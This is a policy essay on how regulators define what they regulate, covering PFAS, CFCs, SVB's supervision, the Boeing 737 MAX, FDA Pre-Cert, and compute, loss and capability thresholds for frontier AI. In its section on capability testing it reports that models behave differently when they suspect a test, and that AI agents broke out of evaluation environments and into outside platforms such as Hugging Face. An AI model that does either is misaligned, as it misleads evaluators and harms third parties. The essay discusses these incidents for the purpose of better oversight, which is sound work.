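Removing individual PFAS has reduced people's exposure to those chemicals. 3M stopped making one of them, PFOS, in the early 2000s, and by 2017–18 average levels in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 85%. But DuPont replaced another, PFOA, with a shorter PFAS, GenX, which scientists later found in drinking water in North Carolina. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since linked GenX to liver damage in animals.

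In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting nearly all PFAS in the EU as one class, with temporary exemptions where no alternative exists. They argue mainly that the chemicals all persist, or break down into others that do, so they will build up as long as releases continue. Testing more than 10,000 substances separately would take decades. Manufacturers object that the chemicals differ greatly in toxicity and in how easily they enter the body, and that medical devices and computer chips depend on some of them.

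The 2025 revision of the EU's proposal to restrict PFAS as a class includes an option to let some industries keep using the chemicals if they control their emissions. The rule would still apply to those industries because their chemicals belong to the class, but it would require careful handling instead of banning use. The EU had not adopted the restriction by early December 2026, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

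Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an older class of chemicals, provide better evidence. They were once common in refrigerators and aerosols, and they damage the ozone layer because they carry chlorine high into the atmosphere. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, companies first switched to HCFCs, which also contain chlorine but do less damage. Governments then added HCFCs to the treaty, and companies switched to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. The amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere has fallen and the ozone layer is recovering, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases that contribute to global warming.

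### Does the defining feature explain the results?

| Category | Does the defining feature cause the harm? | Is it costly to change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles, by fittings | Mostly no | No | Legal versions outsold the originals |
| Assault pistols, by fittings | Mostly no | No | Production and criminal use fell |
| Magazines over 10 rounds | Partly | Yes | Criminal use did not fall in the 1990s |
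| Individual synthetic cannabinoids | No, related molecules act alike | No | Sellers switched within months |
| Fentanyl variants, as a class | Largely | Yes, within the class | Variants became rarer, but deaths rose |
| BPA | No, related molecules act alike | No | Manufacturers switched to BPS |
| CFCs and HCFCs | Yes | Yes | Chlorine fell and ozone began to recover |

Assault pistols do not fit this pattern. Their fittings were superficial and cheap to remove, and Intratec removed them, but the market still collapsed, apparently because buyers wanted the fittings. Changing a feature that has little to do with danger can still drive customers away if that feature is what attracts them, as an intimidating appearance may be for some owners of XL Bullies.

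The limit on magazine capacity was hard to evade because manufacturers could comply only by making smaller magazines. The ban still failed to reduce criminal use of larger magazines in its first years because so many old ones remained legal. A well-defined category makes little difference at first if millions of the banned items are already in circulation.

The explanation predicts what happened to the banned fentanyl variants but not to deaths. The fentanyl structure produces the dangerous effect, but other structures do too, and ordinary fentanyl remained available. A training compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness if developers can reach the same dangerous ability with less compute.

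The UK tried to stop sellers from replacing banned drugs with any legal substitute by defining drugs by their effect. Since May 2016, the Psychoactive Substances Act has banned the supply of almost anything that people take to alter their mental state, with exceptions such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A seller cannot alter a drug to escape that definition without removing the effect that customers pay for. Shops largely stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers took over some of the trade. In England and Wales, registered deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then returned to 125 in 2018.

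## What happened when banks, aircraft makers and software firms were regulated as organisations?

Regulators who examined whole firms often found serious problems, but did not always get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. In aviation, the US regulator relied on Boeing's own staff to do much of the checking of new aircraft, and two 737 MAX jets crashed within five months. The US Food and Drug Administration tested whether approving a trusted developer of medical software could replace part of the review of its products. It concluded that many products would still need their own checks.

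Some proposals for AI, including Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would also regulate developers as organisations. How well these proposals work will depend partly on when a firm's good processes can replace checks on its products.

### How a regulator supervises a firm

Banking has the most developed system. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collects confidential data from the banks it supervises and sends examiners to study how they measure and control risk. The examiners rate each bank on areas such as capital and management, and formally notify it of any weakness it must address. If it doesn't, they can lower its rating or begin enforcement action, but the bank's directors and managers still run it.

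This kind of supervision requires access to the firm's records, examiners who can understand them, and a way to choose which firms to watch most closely. The Federal Reserve chooses mostly by size, with separate groups for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, those with $10 billion to $100 billion, and those with more. A few very large global banks have their own group. Closer supervision is therefore triggered mostly by the company's size, while most of the duties concern how its managers behave.

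Bank regulators have long argued over whether to write rules for firms or for activities. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, classifies rules by what they constrain. An AI rule, by contrast, is called entity-based because of what triggers it.

In their scheme, an activity-based rule limits one activity on its own. If a rule caps mortgages at 80% of a home's value, a lender can lend at most $400,000 on a $500,000 house, however it raises the money. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities. A capital requirement, for example, compares the money a bank has from its shareholders with the riskiness of its loans, so it depends on how the bank lends and how it funds itself.

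Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules when an activity can break down even though the firms performing it are sound, and when regulators can fix the problem in isolation. Technical standards for payment systems are an example. They prefer entity-based rules when the danger is that a firm will fail and stop providing important services. Much of the danger in finance is of this kind because it comes from combinations, such as lending for 30 years with money that depositors can withdraw tomorrow.

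Each approach also leaves gaps. A rule that covers only one type of firm misses business that moves to another type, as the IMF (2014) illustrates, and a rule that covers only one activity misses firms that switch to a different risky activity. Borio and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of rule.

They would regulate a company that handles half of a country's payments more strictly than one that handles 1%, because it can do more damage. They therefore reject the common view that activity-based rules should treat all competitors alike. *Fintech regulation* (2021), also from the Bank for International Settlements, argues for more entity-based rules for large technology companies that move into finance.

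### Staying under the threshold

If a rule depends on size, firms have a reason to stay small. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found unusually many banks just below both thresholds. These clusters had not existed before the law, and there were none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where the rules did not change.

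Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Some banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion in assets, then crossed the threshold at once by buying another bank, which let them spread the cost of the new rules over a much larger business.

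Alvero and colleagues used the clusters to estimate what the rules cost, since banks will give up more growth to avoid more expensive rules. They put the cost at 0.41% of annual profits for a bank with more than $10 billion in assets, and another 0.11% above $50 billion. A bank with $50 billion in assets would typically make $800 million a year in profit, or 1.6% of its assets, so the rules would cost it 0.52% of that profit, or $4.16 million a year. That is enough to hire about 52 compliance officers, but well below the costs that banks themselves had reported.

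In 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank standards from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that after the new rules took effect, the cluster of banks below $50 billion faded and banks grew past that size about twice as often. New clusters appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

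The clusters moved when the thresholds moved, which is strong evidence that the rules caused the clustering. It is harder to tell how much growth the higher thresholds prevented, because few banks are that large. Four grew past $100 billion in the years studied before the change, and five did afterwards.

A bank that stays smaller to avoid stricter rules will usually do less damage if it fails, so the threshold may reduce risk even among banks that escape those rules. The $500 million revenue test in California's AI law does not have the same benefit, because a developer that held back sales to stay below it could still have a model as dangerous as a larger company's.

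### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology and life sciences companies and the funds that invested in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

Banks routinely take deposits and buy bonds, but the combination was dangerous when interest rates rose. A $100 bond that pays 1.5% a year for ten years is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can still get its $100 back by holding the bond until it matures, but it takes the loss if it must sell early to repay depositors.

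On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

In its review, published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's directors and managers first. But it also found that supervisors had known about many of the problems. SVB had about three times as many open supervisory findings as similar banks. It had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, yet supervisors issued no formal finding about this risk until November 2022. They rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting weaknesses.

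Part of the trouble was that supervisors had too few people and too little time. Between 2016 and 2022, banking sector assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. Scheduled hours for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Examiners usually came from teams that dealt with small and regional banks, and some may have had little experience with an institution as complex as SVB was becoming.

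They also relied on a poor proxy for a bank's stability. One standard measure was the share of its deposits classed as "core", a category that left out some kinds of deposit that tend to move quickly. SVB did well on this measure because its large business accounts counted as core, although most of that money was uninsured and the businesses could withdraw it at once.

SVB moved into the group for large banks in 2021, and its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. The new team inherited the old satisfactory ratings and was reluctant to reverse them quickly. Once it decided to act, it spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its management and risk controls. The bank failed before the supervisors delivered the agreement.

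The 2018 law contributed to these delays. After it passed, the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for close supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed close supervision of SVB by at least three years. Long transition periods then delayed some of the rules that did apply. The table uses the Federal Reserve's comparison of SVB's actual requirements with those it would have faced under the earlier rules.

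| Requirement | Rules in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2024 | 2020 |
| Enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress | Not yet in force | $14 billion short in February 2023 |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital, giving a ratio of 12.1% | Counted, giving a ratio of 10.4% |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | Not required | Required |

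An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a tenth of the withdrawals SVB suffered or expected in those two days. The stricter rules would more likely have helped earlier, by making the bank's weakness visible and forcing managers to deal with it. But the Federal Reserve also noted that SVB might have avoided some of these rules. The liquidity and capital rules in the table applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB exceeded only the foreign exposure threshold, so it could have avoided the rules by cutting its foreign business.

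Others put less weight on the 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, described another argument, that the ordinary standards for all banks should have caught SVB's problems. The record largely supports this argument. Supervisors had the access and the legal power to act well before SVB failed, though stricter rules might have made them act sooner.

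Silicon Valley Bank's internal tests show the risk of relying on a firm's own processes. From July 2022 the law required the bank to test whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it repeatedly failed these tests. Managers responded partly by adopting less cautious assumptions, which hid some of the risk. Supervisors treated the failures as operational, although the failures violated a regulation. A firm's test of itself protects the public only if the firm can't simply change the test and the regulator responds to a bad result.

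One bank failure cannot show how often supervision works, because the public rarely hears when examiners persuade a bank to fix a problem in time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators check both the product and the organisation that makes it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes three approvals that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives before an airliner carries passengers. A type certificate covers the design. A production certificate covers the factory and its quality controls, so that the maker can reproduce the design reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

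The FAA delegates some of this work, authorising some manufacturers to use their own employees to carry out tests, inspections and approvals on its behalf. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners, had about 40 staff. Boeing could act for the FAA in all three kinds of certification.

A good argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA says that leaving routine work to them lets its own staff concentrate on safety-critical and novel features, but that requires the FAA to know which features those are.

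The 737 MAX had such a feature in its flight control software, a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could force the aircraft into a dive, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

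In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, during Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault on a flight the previous day, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out how to cut the power to the system. The crew did not record this step in the maintenance log. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed another 157 people.

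The check on the product was weaker than it would have been for a new type. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 by amending the 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967. It can do this when it judges that the changes are too limited to require a substantially complete investigation of the aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, and even modest changes can add up over such a series to an aircraft very different from the first.

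Boeing's own checks failed too. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's engineers made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, its managers were not open about problems, and the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main factors pressure to produce aircraft quickly and the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who also represented the FAA.

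House investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This undermined the case for delegation, because the FAA could not concentrate on the most dangerous new features if the company that understood them best did not fully explain them.

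Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But Elias notes that several other inquiries also raised concerns about the amended certificate and the FAA's use of delegation. Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice in under five months.

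Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. It also made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who do delegated work. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* adds that the law ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical staff.

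The reform strengthened the checks on aircraft as well. It limited the FAA's power to delegate the review of key safety features, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, and tightened the process for certifying changes to existing aircraft. Manufacturers also had to adopt safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and reducing risks across the company. Senator Cantwell's office says these must include a confidential way for employees to report concerns.

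The new law did not quickly solve Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The design was sound in this respect, but the factory did not follow it, and a type certificate alone cannot prevent that.

Aviation, to which Anthropic has compared its proposals for AI, therefore offers only limited support for trusting a firm's processes. A regulator can reasonably rely on those processes in place of its own checks for routine work, such as building the thousandth aircraft to a proven design, if it inspects often enough to see whether staff follow them. But they are a poor substitute when the design contains something new, because a process that worked for earlier products may rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

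### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The FDA had a different reason to look at firms instead of products. Congress wrote the basic framework for regulating medical devices in 1976, long before developers could update a product every few weeks. Reviewing software like heart valves can delay useful improvements, including security fixes.

In 2017 the FDA started a pilot programme called Pre-Cert for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would appraise the developer, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, shorten the review if it did, and monitor how the product performed afterwards.

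Nine companies took part in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot. The agency could not easily include more, because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more respondents. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two tests of the approach. In one, the agency went back to products it had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of its appraisal of the developer. In the other, it set out to compare new applications with mock versions prepared under the Pre-Cert approach.

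Every product in the tests still went through the normal review, so the pilot could show whether an appraisal gave reviewers the information they needed, but not how patient safety would be affected if the FDA relied on it.

Short summaries of the appraisals left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not taken part in the appraisals. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the developer had passed, which they would not be expected to re-examine, or a detailed report they could examine themselves.

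The FDA learned more from measuring how a company's processes performed than from reading the company's written procedures alone. A company with an excellent written policy on fixing faults might still leave serious ones open for months. The agency collected 250 possible measures, on topics such as complaints, defects and security. But it had not set its criteria before the appraisals began, so the results were too vague to support decisions about products.

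The FDA could not require the companies to provide anything beyond what existing law demanded, so it depended on volunteers, and their information was hard to compare. The law also limited formal use of the new approach to a route called De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Few of the nine companies' products qualified.

Another problem was that De Novo sets rules for a type of product, not for one company, so the FDA could not limit the new treatment to the developers it trusted. Suppose the agency had used De Novo to approve a sleep-monitoring app from a developer it had appraised, with special requirements designed for the pilot. Those requirements would also have applied to any competitor that later showed its app was substantially equivalent, even if the FDA had never examined that competitor.

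The FDA therefore decided that it could not implement the programme without new legislation, which it suggested should supplement existing approval routes rather than replace them. At least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the necessary powers, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

Even with new powers, the FDA would still have had to check products. It found that appraising a developer could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk ones. Even for low-risk devices, it still had to work out which, if any, needed only an appraisal of the developer.

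It did find that some information about a company could count towards the review of several products. If a developer sells ten health apps, one appraisal could cover how it tests updates and tracks faults in all of them. But someone still has to test an individual app on patient data to find out whether it can detect an irregular heartbeat.

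## How well do training compute and tested capability identify dangerous models?

Training compute helps regulators decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, although some of them had extended what AI could do. Tests of a model's abilities measure danger more directly. But they can miss an ability, they produce results only after training, and a developer whose duties depend on the results has a reason not to test thoroughly.

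### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute, C, from its size and the amount of data it learns from:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that become the model's weights. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, predicting what comes next takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

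Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12), or about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

Training on this scale takes months even with many chips. A developer with 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would have a total of 10^19 operations per second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. With twice as many chips, it would take about 58 days.

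For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

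### The case for compute

A developer chooses the size of a model and of its training dataset before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a compute rule will apply. A regulator can later check the developer's compute figure against records of how many chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long.

People without those records do much worse. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov had to revise an estimate of about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the company's disclosure. An outsider who knows only how many chips a company used can get the total badly wrong, partly because chips usually perform 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform it 4.4 times as fast.

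Capability tends to rise with training compute. When developers use similar methods, larger models trained on more data usually predict text better and can do more tasks. The relationship weakens when methods change.

The cost of large training runs keeps most small developers outside a compute rule. With the chips in the example above, 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one successful run would cost roughly $140 million, excluding staff. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which many venture-backed companies could afford.

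Compute works better as a first filter than as the only test. In the earlier example, five of 50 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold covers ten models, including four of the dangerous ones. Suppose a capability test detects 90% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The table shows the average results.

| Method | Models tested | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
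|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Test every model | 50 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Compute filter, then test | 10 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

Filtering by compute and then testing spares almost all the harmless models and needs a fifth as many tests as testing every model. But it misses more dangerous models, because nobody tests the dangerous model below the compute threshold. If three of the five dangerous models were below it, this method would find only 1.8 of the five on average. The filter's value therefore depends on how many dangerous models developers can build with little compute.

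### More models above the line, and more capable ones below it

The US government first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models were above the threshold. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will be above it by 2030. If that is right, a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover many ordinary ones.

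Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the same threshold also misses capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. backslashN relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low because Anthropic left out later training stages.

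Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. One model above that threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But the state requires a report at release only for models that are themselves above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a very capable model without publishing a report if training it took 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

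In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold.

A fixed threshold misses more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to produce in 2026, and the amount falls by two-thirds each year. Developers would need about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027, below the American threshold, and 7.4 × 10^24 in 2029, below the European one. The rate is an assumption, though Nesov guessed that new training methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute.

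Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs, takes even less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 reasoning model, to train smaller models. One, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, on several maths and coding tests. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, its extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the model it started from.

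Both models are now far behind the frontier, and maths tests do not measure danger. Still, writing code takes similar skills to finding flaws in it, and developers can now distil from much stronger teacher models. Maldonado lists other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, such as pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little.

Training totals also leave out the compute that a model uses to answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, fewer than in training because the model doesn't adjust its parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user lets it generate a million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts, it uses 4 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much. The model may then solve problems that it couldn't solve in a short answer, even though its training compute hasn't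 changed.

### What counts towards the total?

California's training compute total includes later stages of training, but the legal definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* does not mention synthetic data (training examples generated by another model). The EU AI Act's recitals include the computing used to generate such data.

Suppose Pellworth, the imaginary developer of Heron, trains a smaller model, Wren. The final training run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating training examples with Heron takes another 1.5 × 10^25. Pellworth had already used 4 × 10^25 on a version of Wren that it discarded. Heron's own training took 1.1 × 10^26.

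| What Pellworth counts | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Wren's final training | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Synthetic data from Heron | 6.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The failed run | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Heron's training, as Wren's teacher | 2.15 × 10^26 | Yes |

The compute used to generate synthetic data should arguably count toward Wren's total, because the data contribute to Wren's abilities and can replace some ordinary training. But Pellworth might use the same data for ten models, and it is unclear whether to count all of that compute toward each model or only a tenth of it. If Pellworth downloads someone else's synthetic data, it may not know how much compute was used to generate them.

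Failed runs are easier to exclude in principle, because a discarded model's weights contribute nothing to the finished one. But it is difficult to decide what counts as failed. If Pellworth restarts from a version saved halfway through a failed run, the first half contributed to Wren, and a rule that excludes failed runs should still count it.

If a student model's compute total leaves out its teacher's training, a developer can pass on the benefits of a huge training run without counting that run's compute. Including the teacher's training would be too broad, because a tiny model that learned to summarise emails from the teacher's examples would count as a frontier model. New York's original bill avoided this problem by naming distilled models separately.

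Reinforcement learning raises a similar question because a model may generate far more attempts than it learns from. If a model with 200 billion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from five trillion, the attempts take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the learning takes 6 × 10^24. Together they exceed the EU threshold, but the learning alone does not. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems to cover both.

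When several companies work on one model, lawmakers must also decide whose compute counts. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that makes small changes to a huge open-weight model therefore seems to be exempt. But if two unrelated companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model, arguably neither is a frontier developer, even though the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

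### Measuring prediction instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained with reinforcement learning. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. If the probability rises to one in eight, the loss falls to about 2.08. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute does not rise.

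OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration. But a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a better measure for pacing AI than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

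Pretraining loss can also miss differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which California's compute count includes but pretraining loss does not reflect.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that using loss as a limit has drawbacks. Two of these, in Lorica's summary, are that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use any delay to find better training methods. OpenAI also measured loss on text from its own codebase, so an industry-wide rule would need a shared test set that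 developers could not train on.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold avoids most of these accounting problems. If the concern is that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, testers can give it such networks to attack. The rule then covers only models that succeed, so it can include a small distilled model and exempt a huge one.

California's law already makes some use of capability thresholds. A 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have required developers to publish capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded them and record what they did in response. The final law requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they define and assess such thresholds. But compute and revenue determine which developers must do this, and each developer chooses its own thresholds.

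Tests can provide good evidence that a model can carry out an attack, but weaker evidence that it cannot. If a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 2% of attempts, testers who make ten attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing at least one success. With 200 attempts the chance is 98%, and a criminal with enough money could make thousands. Testers may also fail to give the model useful software or clear instructions, or may not think to test for the ability.

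Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model is more careful in tests than in ordinary use, the results can make it look safer than it is. Two models with the same abilities may behave very differently, so a capability score alone cannot show what a model is likely to do.

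Capability test results may come too late to prevent the first harm. Testers can examine partly trained versions, but they can't learn what the finished model can do until it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally. Testing can also be dangerous. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A rule that applied only after the final test result would not have required precautions during those tests.

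A developer that has to delay a profitable product if it finds a dangerous ability has a reason to test the product with fewer attempts or easier tasks, which it could do without lying about any result. After failing stress tests, Silicon Valley Bank similarly adopted less cautious assumptions. The one-free-bite rule also gives dog owners a reason not to find out whether their dog is dangerous.

One remedy is to apply the duties unless the developer can show that its model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic followed this approach voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company could no longer rule out, from its tests, that the model could seriously help someone make a biological or similar weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid the duties by skipping a test. It could still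 try to avoid them by running a weak test and presenting the result as reassuring, so someone else would have to judge whether the test was good enough.

### Outside tests and moving definitions

California may require outside testing. In November 2026, a state report recommended that companies undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, under state standards. The Governor of California says two recently signed laws will help supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

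Outside testers have less reason to avoid bad news, provided that the developer cannot choose the most lenient ones or drop those who find problems. They also need enough computing power to make many attempts and, ideally, access to a version of the model without its usual refusals. Without that access, they may mistake a removable safeguard for a lack of ability. An outside body that depends on the company for information may also not get enough of it, as when Boeing failed to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enough about its flight control software.

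*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has begun doing this voluntarily. These evaluators could see tests the company abandoned as well as those it published. But the supply of good testers is limited. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

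Another proposal would define frontier models by comparison with the best ones available. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The aim is to keep the category small as ordinary models improve. The EU tries to do the same by comparing models with the most advanced ones.

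A relative definition can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose a rule covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the record rises from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27. The rule then no longer covers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the model's abilities have not changed. A relative definition suits duties that address new and poorly understood abilities. For a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a fixed level of ability makes more sense.

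Relative definitions are also harder for companies to apply. AI developers usually keep their compute totals secret, so a developer may not know the record and cannot then tell whether it is within a tenth of it. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a threshold each year that developers could plan around.

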